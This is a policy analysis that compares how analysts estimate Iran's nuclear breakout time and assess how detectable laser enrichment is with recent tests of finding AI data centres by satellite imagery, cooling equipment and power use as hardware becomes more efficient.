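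Albright and Burkhard calculate that these limits gave a breakout time of 12.4 months, close to the US government's estimate of 12. Both figures assume that Iran would reinstall only its older centrifuges from storage. If it also reinstalled about 1,000 machines of a more advanced type, the time would fall to seven or eight months. Albright and Burkhard think Iran would have done this early in a breakout, and they complain that supporters of the deal did not welcome public discussion of the assumption. Even seven months would have been more than three times the 2.2 months they calculate for the period just before the limits took effect.

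The one-year breakout time was meant to be temporary. After seeing Iran's confidential plans for expanding enrichment later in the deal, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that it would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year.

Breakout time fell much sooner, once Iran began exceeding the limits. By February 2020 Albright and Burkhard put it at 3.1 to 4.6 months. They did not know whether most of Iran's stock was enriched to nearer 3.5 or 4.5 percent. About 900 kg would be enough for one weapon at 4.5 percent, but at 3.5 percent Iran would need 1,250 kg, slightly more than it had, and would have to make up the shortfall with natural uranium.

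Iran later built up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and analysts began to measure its breakout time in days. In December 2024, *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*, from USIP's Iran Primer, reported expert estimates as low as ten days. In the month before the Israeli and American attacks, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 DIA Statement for the Record* (2025) put breakout time at "probably less than one week."

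| Period | Estimated breakout time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 1.0–1.6 months (Albright and Burkhard); 2–3 months (Arms Control Association) | Iran uses its 20 percent stock |
| Just before January 2016 | 2.2 months (Albright and Burkhard) | More than 18,000 older centrifuges and a large stock at about 3.5 percent |
| Under the deal, from January 2016 | 12.4 months, or 7–8 months (Albright and Burkhard) | Iran reinstalls only older centrifuges, or advanced ones too |
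| February 2020 | 3.1–4.6 months (Albright and Burkhard) | Stock enriched to 4.5 or 3.5 percent; advanced centrifuges return |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week (Defense Intelligence Agency) | Larger and more highly enriched stock; detailed assumptions not published |

### Estimates after the strikes

Most estimates since June 2025 measure the time Iran would need to build a complete weapon, rather than breakout time. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (Arab News, May 2026), a Reuters report, says American agencies put this at three to six months before the strikes and nine months to a year afterwards. Two months of renewed war in 2026 did not change the second estimate. James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, independent experts cited in CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, thought Iran could still build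 a weapon in a year.

By the agencies' estimates, the strikes therefore added about six months. Before the strikes, enrichment would have taken only about a week of the three to six months, and building the weapon would have taken nearly all the rest. The extra months would probably be needed to restore some enrichment capacity, though Israel's killing of nuclear scientists may also have slowed the work.

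Not everyone agreed with these estimates. An early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment found that the strikes had set Iran back only a few months and left its centrifuges largely intact, according to Fortune (2025). The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong." In February 2026, President Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said that Iran was about a week away from having enough material for a bomb, according to The Washington Times (2026). That matches the estimate from before the strikes, and it could be true only if Iran had a working enrichment plant after the bombing.

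The formula is of limited use here because outsiders no longer know its inputs. They cannot verify where Iran's roughly 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent is, how many centrifuges survived or whether the new Isfahan plant works. The IAEA estimates that this uranium would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, while the wasteful method in the first table would yield about nine. The small plant in that table could process all of it in less than six weeks, so whether Iran has even one such plant matters far more than the difference between nine bombs and ten.

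### From material to a weapon

A breakout estimate covers only the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium gas for a bomb. The state must then turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the weapon and, if it wants to use a missile, make the warhead small enough to fit. The Arms Control Association warns that people who confuse breakout time with the time needed to build a bomb will think a bomb is closer than it is. According to Israeli estimates leaked in June 2020, Iran would need six months to produce the material but about two years to build a bomb.

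Albright and Burkhard accept that building a weapon could take a long time, but they think governments should concentrate on the enriched uranium. Building a weapon doesn't require a large plant, and a state could do much of the work in secret before or during enrichment. If so, enrichment would be the last stage that outsiders could count on seeing, and the months after it would help only governments that knew where to look.

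Breakout time is also based on the assumption that a state would settle for one weapon. The Arms Control Association considers this very unlikely for a country that has never tested a bomb, since a single untested weapon is a poor deterrent. A state that wanted several would need more material and would run a greater risk of discovery. This objection was stronger when Iran had barely enough enriched uranium for one bomb. With a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, the small plant would need only four more days for each additional weapon's worth.

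A short breakout time is also poor evidence that a country has decided to build a weapon. The same 2025 Defense Intelligence Agency statement that put Iran's breakout time at less than a week judged that Iran was almost certainly not producing nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association argued in 2020 that Iran was reducing its breakout time in careful, reversible steps to pressure other governments over sanctions. If those governments assumed that a short breakout time meant a weapon was coming, they could attack a country that was still bargaining.

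### Breakout or a secret plant

The most important objection for detection is that a state might avoid its declared plants altogether. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, calls this "sneak-out". The IAEA had found six countries in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden nuclear activities they should have reported, and none had openly seized declared material while inspectors were watching it. Acton thought hiding was rational because inspectors would probably notice if even a small amount of enriched uranium went missing from a declared plant.

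Acton therefore wanted American negotiators to accept more centrifuges in exchange for better ways to find secret sites. These could include environmental sampling in any public place, monitoring of the ordinary materials needed to make uranium gas, and interviews with scientists without government minders present. The International Crisis Group likewise argued that a fixation on breakout distracts from the greater danger of a secret plant. A brief from Brandeis University added another scenario, "creep-out", in which a state gradually expands enrichment at declared plants while inspectors watch.

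The record supports Acton's account of what states have tried, but breakout time still matters. States may have avoided using their declared plants to make bomb material because inspectors would have caught them in time. They would be much more tempted to use a plant that could produce a bomb's worth of uranium between two inspections. Long breakout times and frequent inspections help deter this, and a treaty that neglected them could make open breakout more common.

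The two routes can also overlap. Defense One notes that a state using only secret sites would need much longer than the usual estimates, which count all the material and centrifuges at its declared plants. Yet Albright and Burkhard calculated about three months for a secret plant with 3,000 advanced centrifuges, slightly less than their central estimate for Iran's declared plants at the time. Their secret plant would start with low-enriched uranium made elsewhere. Iran would have to take this from its declared material and risk detection, or have already built up a hidden supply.

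After the strikes, Lewis told Salem (2025), in *Analyst*, that stealth would matter more to Iran than speed. A stock of 60 percent enriched uranium makes stealth easier because so little enrichment remains to be done. A secret plant a tenth the size of the small one in the first table could make enough for one weapon in about six weeks, if Iran could reach the uranium and feed it in. Before June 2025, inspectors could have noticed such material leaving a declared site. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran has since told the IAEA that it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats. The first warning would now have to come from a source other than inspectors.

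## Assessments of laser enrichment

Centrifuge plants are already easy to hide, and laser enrichment plants might be even easier. Physicists have warned since at least 2010 that laser enrichment could need less space and electricity than centrifuges. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a laser plant at production scale, so estimates of how hard one would be to find rely on models, the developer's claims and a few small experiments.

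### How a laser selects one isotope

Engineers have tried two main ways of separating uranium-235 with a laser tuned to the light it absorbs.

In atomic-vapour separation, the operator heats uranium metal until some of it evaporates. Lasers then knock electrons out of the uranium-235 atoms, giving them an electric charge so that an electric field can pull them towards a collector. The United States worked on the method from the 1970s until 1999, when the company in charge decided that the likely returns did not justify the remaining cost. France gave up its own version a few years later.

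SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) works on uranium hexafluoride, the same gas that centrifuges use. The Australian company Silex Systems developed it. Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), an American company that Silex owns jointly with the uranium producer Cameco, has the exclusive right to commercialise it. According to CSIS's *SILEX*, the laser slightly changes how the uranium-235 molecules behave in a stream of gas, so that downstream equipment can draw off a richer mixture. The plant then repeats the step.

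The size of the plant depends heavily on how much each pass enriches the gas, and public accounts are vague about this. CSIS calls the gain modest but thinks it may exceed a centrifuge's. Breakthrough Journal's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* reports that supporters of the technology expect lasers to need far fewer passes. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the technical details are proprietary, export-controlled and in many cases classified, as NRC's *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (2026) explains.

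### Snyder's model of a small laser plant

*A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (Snyder, 2016) estimates what a weapons programme could do with lasers. Because the SILEX design is secret, Ryan Snyder, a physicist then at Princeton University, modelled a process that may resemble it. The model plant would make 32.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent each year, slightly more than one significant quantity, in a space of 15 by 20 metres. According to Laser Focus World's *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks* (2016), the plant would need less space and energy than a similar one using almost any current centrifuge.

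A later presentation by Snyder (2021), *Proliferation Risks of Laser Enrichment of Uranium*, put the electricity use below 10 kWh per SWU, compared with 50 kWh for Urenco's centrifuges. The table applies these figures to a plant that makes one significant quantity a year from natural uranium, which takes about 5,360 SWU.

| Method | Electricity per SWU | Average power for one significant quantity a year |
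|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 kWh | about 1,500 kW |
| Centrifuges | 50 kWh | about 31 kW |
| Lasers, by Snyder's estimate | under 10 kWh | under about 6 kW |

Switching from diffusion to centrifuges cuts the plant's power demand by more than 1,400 kW, while going from centrifuges to lasers would save only about another 25 kW. The centrifuge plant, at 31 kW, is already hard to tell apart from an ordinary workshop, so the further saving would make little difference to someone searching for it by heat or power use.

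The saving in floor space is also uncertain. A centrifuge plant making one weapon's worth of uranium a year would need roughly 200 to 400 square metres, and Snyder's laser plant would occupy 300. Snyder's presentation put a question mark beside Urenco's centrifuges as a possible exception to the claim that lasers need less room.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, makes the contrast look much larger by comparing plants of very different capacity. Its laser plant is smaller than a basketball court and makes enough uranium for about one weapon a year. The commercial centrifuge plants cover tens of thousands of square metres, and a large one does hundreds of times as much separative work.

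Snyder's estimate could be wrong in either direction. Snyder used the lowest enrichment per pass in the range that Silex Systems claims. The top of that range is ten times higher, and any value above the bottom would make the plant smaller and more efficient. Snyder was less cautious with the energy figure, which depends on an arrangement of the laser equipment that Snyder described as belonging to "imagined designs".

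By 2021 Snyder considered the original paper "fairly limited" and would have paid more attention to the general physics, which a growing number of technologies can use. Researchers have studied using the same principle to separate boron isotopes for cancer treatment, for example. A country could gain relevant experience from such work without enriching any uranium.

### The petition for a proliferation review

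In November 2010 the American Physical Society (APS), a professional body for physicists, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change its licensing rules so that every company applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant would have to assess how the project might help nuclear weapons spread. An APS study group had warned that some new nuclear technologies could be "game changers" because they would be smaller, more efficient and harder to detect.

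According to the petition, the existing process could miss questions such as whether someone could easily alter the design to divert nuclear material, whether someone could build and run the plant without detection, and whether the plant needed unusual components that governments could track. NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) counts 2,389 commenters, most of whom sent identical emails supporting the petition. Of the 52 individual letters, only two opposed it.

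The NRC licensed GLE's first proposed plant, at Wilmington, North Carolina, on 25 September 2012, before ruling on the petition. Two months earlier, Kemp had warned in an article that a licence would bring "a watershed moment for nuclear proliferation" (quoted in Loehrke and Cochran, 2012, *A Watershed Moment for Proliferation*). Kemp expected sensitive information to leak and more states to become interested in SILEX. According to MIT, the NRC's chairman invited Kemp to brief the agency's staff on the benefits of an assessment, and the commissioners split over the issue.

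The NRC rejected the petition in June 2013. It argued that a company has no access to secret intelligence about other countries, so its assessment would have little value. The State Department and other agencies already did this work, and had assessed SILEX in 1999, before the technology moved from Australia to the United States. The NRC also pointed to its own rules on physical security, classified information and accounting for nuclear material.

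This is a reasonable argument about judging other countries' intentions. It is weaker when applied to the petition's three questions, which are largely about engineering. A company knows better than most government agencies how easily someone could alter its design and which parts are unusual. GLE had commissioned or carried out an independent assessment for its own purposes. The APS cited this assessment as evidence that a review need not reveal secrets, cause delay or cost much. GLE left it out of its application, and the NRC did not consider it.

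The NRC said it knew of no enrichment technology too small or too efficient to detect. It cited the Wilmington plant, which would need nearly 100 acres and a main building of about 600,000 square feet (56,000 square metres). But a plant that supplies many power reactors is large whatever method it uses. Urenco's commercial centrifuge plants are easy to find, but that does not make a small centrifuge plant any easier to find. The size of the Wilmington building is therefore weak evidence about whether another country could hide a laser plant less than a hundredth as large.

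The commission did tell its staff to keep checking whether the rules were adequate for enrichment technologies it had not licensed before, as Bavol recorded in *Staff Requirements* (2013). The dispute soon became less urgent because nobody built the plant. Low uranium prices stalled the project, GE-Hitachi decided in 2016 to withdraw from GLE, and the licence ended on 5 January 2021, according to NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment*.

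### Secret experiments in South Korea and Iran

Governments have also used lasers to enrich uranium in secret, though only on a small scale. In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had done so in 2000, using the atomic-vapour method. They produced about 0.2 grams of uranium enriched to an average of about 10 percent, with some reaching 77 percent. The government said it had learned of the experiments while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which had entered into force that February. The IAEA had reportedly asked to visit the institute's laser facilities before then, but South Korea had refused.

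Iran disclosed its experiments under more pressure. In May 2003 an exile group said that Lashkar Ab'ad, west of Tehran, was a secret nuclear site. When IAEA inspectors asked about it, Iran said it had done laser research but had no laser enrichment programme. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, Iran admitted in October that it did have one and had run experiments at Lashkar Ab'ad with undeclared uranium metal. By then Iran had dismantled the equipment and moved it elsewhere.

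*Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* (The National Interest, 2013) reports that in 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security cited satellite images and published documents as evidence that Iran's laser programme might still be active. Satellite images could show activity at a site, but they could not establish whether anyone there was enriching uranium.

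South Korea's work became public through a new reporting duty, and Iran's through an informant's claim and diplomatic pressure. In neither case did the discovery come from a sensor detecting heat, power use or escaping material. Both cases show that a laboratory can enrich uranium with lasers without outsiders noticing. They are poor evidence about whether a weapons plant could go unnoticed, because one significant quantity weighs about 140,000 times as much as the enriched uranium South Korea made. They also reveal little about SILEX, which uses a different process and a different form of uranium.

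### How much danger lasers would add

A government that wants a small, hidden plant can already build one with centrifuges, which independent programmes in Kemp's study developed in about two years on average. SILEX reached the United States under an agreement signed in 1999, and GLE did not finish its large-scale demonstration until 2025. Laser enrichment is less proven than centrifuges, so a weapons programme would have to be very confident in its laser engineers to choose it.

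Specialists point to several technical obstacles. NTI expects powerful lasers to remain hard for many states to obtain. Snyder thinks the hardest part may be extracting the enriched gas and repeating the process until the uranium is highly enriched. The National Interest suggested in 2013 that some laser processes might not suit large-scale production of uranium for weapons.

However, GLE's slow progress is only partial evidence of technical difficulty. The company needed a process cheap enough to compete with centrifuges, and low uranium prices would have hurt it even if the technology had worked perfectly. A weapons programme could accept much higher costs. Snyder warned against treating GLE's commercial success or failure as a measure of whether a state could use the same physics to make weapons material.

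The NRC's description of the Wilmington plant suggests that laser enrichment may have modest practical advantages over centrifuges. The NRC expected the plant to use about as much energy as a centrifuge plant and to be one-third to one-half smaller. These differences are much smaller than those between diffusion and centrifuge plants, though the figures come from a commercial design and may not apply to a small plant.

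NTI also suggests that lasers could shorten breakout time because the plant would need fewer stages. This is doubtful as a general rule, because the number of stages affects neither the separative work needed nor the plant's capacity. A plant with fewer stages could be quicker to rearrange and restart, but centrifuge plants already restart quickly.

A more serious concern is that a laser programme would leave different clues. CSIS notes that such a programme would not need the special metals and carbon-fibre rotors that analysts associate with centrifuges. Many lasers and optical parts are used in medicine, telecommunications and industry, so buying them may attract little attention. Analysts who expect centrifuges could overlook a laser plant even if it were no smaller than a centrifuge plant, much as they overlooked Iraq's electromagnetic plant.

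Trade controls would still provide some chance of warning. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists already include equipment made for laser enrichment and some types of laser, although CSIS wants governments to tighten them. The National Interest cites an expert who argues that much of the equipment for SILEX might have to be custom-made, so orders for it would stand out. A SILEX-type plant would also need uranium hexafluoride. Kemp proposed looking for hidden plants that make this gas, and if inspectors could find them, the method would work for laser enrichment as well as for centrifuges.

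On this evidence, the smaller size of laser plants would add little to the danger. Lasers would add more if they gave governments a way to make weapons uranium that intelligence agencies and export officials were not used to recognising. It is unclear how many countries could do this.

### Paducah and other programmes in late 2026

The NRC licensed GLE's second proposed plant on 30 November 2026, after a 16-month review. The Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility would stand next to the old diffusion plant in Kentucky. GLE plans to take the waste left by the old plant, which still contains about 0.25 percent uranium-235, and enrich it back to the natural level. The licence also allows GLE to enrich natural uranium up to 8 percent for reactor fuel.

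GLE expects the plant to begin operating in 2030 and to reach its full capacity of 6 million SWU a year in 2036. That is more than current American production, which NTI puts at roughly 4.8 million SWU a year. The plant would be easy to find, because the site covers 130 hectares and would have two electrical substations.

GLE has not yet decided to finance the plant. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the company has started preparing the site and is still scaling up the technology. An independent review put the process at level 6 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which generally means a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. CSIS describes this as a demonstration at industrial scale, but GLE was still working towards level 7 when it received the licence.

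The NRC's draft environmental statement of March 2026 excluded nonproliferation, IAEA safeguards and the technical readiness of laser enrichment. The first two exclusions are unsurprising in an environmental review, and a separate NRC review covered safety and security. But 16 years after the APS petition, the environmental review did not examine whether success at Paducah would make secret laser plants more likely elsewhere.

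Much less is public about other countries' programmes. In 2016, Laser Focus World reported research on relevant lasers in Russia, India and China. In 2021, Snyder named France and Argentina as countries developing lasers that could be useful for either enrichment or detecting chemicals. Such research does not prove that a government plans to enrich uranium. In the United States, LIS Technologies is also developing laser enrichment, according to R&D World's *A new method of uranium enrichment*.

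### Judging a plant before anyone builds it

A regulator has the most influence over a new enrichment technology before the first plant opens. If it waits for measurements from a working plant, that plant's success may already have shown other governments that the technology works. Snyder notes that gaseous diffusion spread to several countries and that 12 now use centrifuges. He expects laser enrichment to spread too if GLE succeeds. The NRC does not consider this possible spread when it decides whether to grant a licence.

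The claims on both sides of the dispute were hard to check. A GLE official said in 2010 that SILEX plants would have detectable signatures but did not specify them, according to The National Interest. In 2013 the NRC likewise said it expected such plants to have "unique environmental signatures", without publishing measurements. Snyder's model can be scrutinised because its assumptions are public, but it describes a plant that nobody has built. Anyone assessing whether new AI hardware could make data centres too small to find would also have to rely on the maker's claims and calculations at first.

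Prototypes can provide better evidence early. GLE's test facility at Wilmington has progressed to an industrial-sized separator, according to NRC's newer *Global Laser Enrichment* page. Government scientists could measure its heat, electricity use and any escaping material, then estimate what a small plant would emit. They may already have done so in secret, since the APS petition mentioned a US Department of Energy project on detecting laser enrichment. The 1999 government assessment could not have used measurements from GLE's facility, because GLE did not exist until 2007.

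CSIS wants a comprehensive public assessment of laser enrichment, partly because much of the debate still relies on studies of older methods. Scientists could publish general conclusions about detectability without revealing how the separator works. Good measurements from Wilmington would show whether the signatures that GLE and the NRC expected exist, and how far away a sensor could detect them. They would still leave some uncertainty, because a weapons programme might use different lasers and would not have to make cheap fuel.

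## Tests of detecting AI data centres as they shrink

Researchers can test how well they find AI data centres because many already exist, whereas nobody can yet measure a full-scale laser enrichment plant. Since 2025, several groups have run such tests using public records and satellite images. They have done well at finding sites that draw tens or hundreds of megawatts (MW), many of which the owners had publicly announced. There is much less evidence about sites below 10 MW, and the main test at that size covers just four of them.

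### How Epoch AI finds and measures sites

Epoch AI launched its catalogue of AI data centres in November 2025 with more than a dozen sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say it located facilities housing about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or roughly three million. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, though Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The 15 percent figure is a share of chips and the later ones are shares of computing capacity, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress.

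Most leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. The New York Times, for example, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, analysts searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They compared the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Analysts sometimes find sites in images by chance. They came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in an Ohio business park while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre, but they already expected to find data centres there.

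A data centre can look much like a warehouse or factory from above, so analysts look for a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units also help them estimate how much power the site uses, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume becomes heat. Analysts count the units and estimate each one's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. They then calculate IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment:

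IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Epoch AI says that about 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the data it later used to check the model, which partly explains the good fit. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can also cause a large error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, this mistake produced an estimate of 1,500 MW, unrealistic for a building of that size.

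Like Reeves's estimate for Novouralsk, these calculations measure sites that analysts have already found. Epoch AI's 46 percent is not a detection rate either, because its analysts prioritise large sites and mostly leave out those that opened before 2024, so some of the missing capacity may be easy to find. But the analysts also depend heavily on company announcements and permits, which a government breaking a treaty would try not to provide. Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites will be too obscure to appear in its sources, and that sites below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity.

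Even a large AI data centre can lack the usual visible clues. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

### Following construction from space

A trained imagery analyst examined two very large sites for the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's catalogue, so the study is not a fully independent check on it.

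The first site was a planned 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun. A free satellite image from the day before supported this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed ground. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork was at best nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase, but anyone relying on its announcement would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

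The second site was Colossus, a data centre that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The analyst found a substation about the same size as one with a planned capacity of 150 MW and inferred that it could supply a similar amount. The local utility's plans supported this inference. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with an expected capacity of 300 MW. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although the available permits covered only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines.

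In both cases the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that satellite images are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres whose locations are unknown. It focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warned that even buildings this large might look too ordinary to identify without a known location. Smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings, as some of the Soviet centrifuges at Novouralsk did, leaving little or no construction to show up in satellite images.

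### Programs that sort satellite images

People cannot closely inspect every building in a large country, so a search for data centres would need software to narrow the list. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every tested data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites were tested or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres.

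Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A classifier that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the 10 MW threshold is a round number, and the classifier might start to fail well below it.

False alarms matter because ordinary buildings vastly outnumber data centres. In a country with a million commercial buildings, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary buildings would produce about 10,000 false alarms. That is more than seven times 1,325, the highest estimate Koopmanschap and Barten cite for the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Analysts could check the flagged buildings in sharper images, but this would work only if data centres had visible features that the other buildings lacked.

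*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026), a larger and somewhat encouraging test, used 18,756 sets of free satellite images to compare how well AI models identify types of facility, such as airports, power plants and data centres. Each image covered an area 600 metres across, centred on a facility that volunteers had labelled on the public map OpenStreetMap. Training and test images came from separate blocks of territory, so that a model could not succeed just by recognising a familiar area.

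The best model's F1 score for data centres was 77.6 percent. F1 combines the share of data centres that the model finds with the share of its "data centre" labels that are correct. If these shares were equal, the model would miss about 22 percent of data centres, and about 22 percent of its "data centre" labels would be wrong.

This model was originally trained on ordinary photographs from the web, yet it outperformed several models designed for satellite images. When Guthrie and colleagues retrained it with only 30 percent of the labelled images, its average score across ten types of facility fell from 57.9 to 52.5 percent. An inspectorate might therefore be able to adapt an existing model without collecting a huge number of examples.

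However, this test was easier than searching a country. Every image contained a known piece of infrastructure, so the models never had to reject ordinary offices and warehouses. The data-centre score also combines sites of all sizes. Each pixel was 10 metres wide, so a 2,000-square-metre building would cover only 20 pixels. Epoch AI prefers pixels 30 centimetres wide or smaller for counting cooling fans.

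### Cooling and power use at smaller sizes

In a July 2026 analysis, Koopmanschap and Barten examined whether the cooling equipment or electricity demand of facilities with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents would stand out. The table summarises their findings, with building figures for the United States.

| Facility size | Power | Usual cooling equipment | How common the equipment is | Others with steady demand on this scale |
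|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 m² and 43% of larger ones | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, factories |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of commercial buildings | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of commercial buildings | Ordinary mid-size businesses |

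The largest of these facilities needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space but must get rid of 10 MW of heat, so its cooling equipment would look out of place beside a building that small. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW facility would normally use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket. A 100 kW facility could fit inside a 12-metre container, with cooling units that look like ordinary air conditioning.

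The percentages in the table alone don't show a sharp change between 10 MW and 1 MW. About 3 percent of buildings below the largest size have cooling towers, and 3 percent of all commercial buildings have central chillers. A better argument for a sharp change is that a 10 MW facility needs tall rows of towers on the ground, while many ordinary buildings have only small units on the roof. An analyst would need a high-resolution image to tell the two apart.

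Electricity records might help reveal data centres because their demand stays nearly constant, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and some other users also need constant power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, which is probably too low, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 100 kW. An electricity company would notice a 10 MW customer, but it could not tell from the demand alone that the customer was running AI. A 100 kW facility would be one of millions of similar customers in the United States.

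Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and its records would not include a site that generated all its own power. But large generators can be visible, as the turbines at Colossus were.

Heat may remain useful at smaller sizes than these other clues do. A 10 MW facility covering 2,000 square metres uses 5,000 watts per square metre. That is about 30 times the figure Wood and colleagues give for a centrifuge plant and half their figure for a diffusion plant. A 1 MW facility with equally dense equipment would occupy about 200 square metres. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images at resolutions of up to 3.5 metres, so the building would fill about 16 pixels.

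In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest that data centres may stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day because their chips run constantly. If so, repeated thermal images could help distinguish them from workshops that cool down at night. The idea still needs testing, and the Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that satellites could tell an AI data centre from one doing other work, so inspectors would still have to check what a detected data centre is used for.

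### What a 50-fold efficiency gain would do

If new AI hardware cut electricity use 50-fold, as the switch from diffusion to centrifuges did, a 100 MW site doing the same amount of computing would need only 2 MW, assuming its cooling needs fell in proportion. That is less than the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed.

The table shows the same calculation for the five most powerful sites in Epoch AI's catalogue in late 2026. It also includes the average of all 96 sites, which together have 15,100 MW of IT power.

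| Site | IT power in late 2026 | After a 50-fold gain | Compared with the 10 MW line |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 21 MW | Above |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 19 MW | Above |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 16 MW | Above |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 13 MW | Above |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | 9.5 MW | Just below |
| Average of the 96 sites | 157 MW | 3.1 MW | Below |

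Colossus 2, the largest site in September 2026, would fall to about 19 MW and remain above the tested line. Any site now under 500 MW would fall below it. By IT power, only the four largest sites in the catalogue would stay above the line. Total power, which includes cooling, is 20 to 50 percent higher, so using it would also keep the Malaysian site and perhaps some others above the line, but most of the 96 sites would still fall below. In practice, developers may use more efficient hardware to do more computing rather than shrink their sites, and the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

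A 50-fold gain in computing per watt would make a fixed compute threshold much harder to enforce. Today 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW. After the gain they would draw 200 kW, the same as Habib's estimate for a small centrifuge plant, and a 10 MW site could hold 500,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten's limits apply to current hardware, because cameras and electricity records detect the effects of power use and computing per megawatt can change. It already varies between sites. New Carlisle has more IT power than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less computing capacity.

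Some proposed thresholds are well below the size tested. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor facilities above 16 H100-equivalents, or about 16 kilowatts. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require licences for computing above 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 50 and 500 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. Satellites probably could not identify facilities this small today, so enforcement would depend more on other evidence, such as records of chip ownership.

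### Intelligence agencies and deliberate hiding

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open study. That study is evidence that a facility of this size can be detected, but it does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities, since they can combine satellite images with informants and other secret sources. Suppliers and staff could reveal a hidden data centre, as with secret enrichment plants, though a small one would need fewer of them.

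Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if operators deliberately hid their facilities, which would make detection harder, nobody could fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such facilities would draw about 10 to 100 MW today. They still think a facility at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They stress that these judgements are very uncertain, because researchers have studied deliberate hiding much less than ordinary detection.

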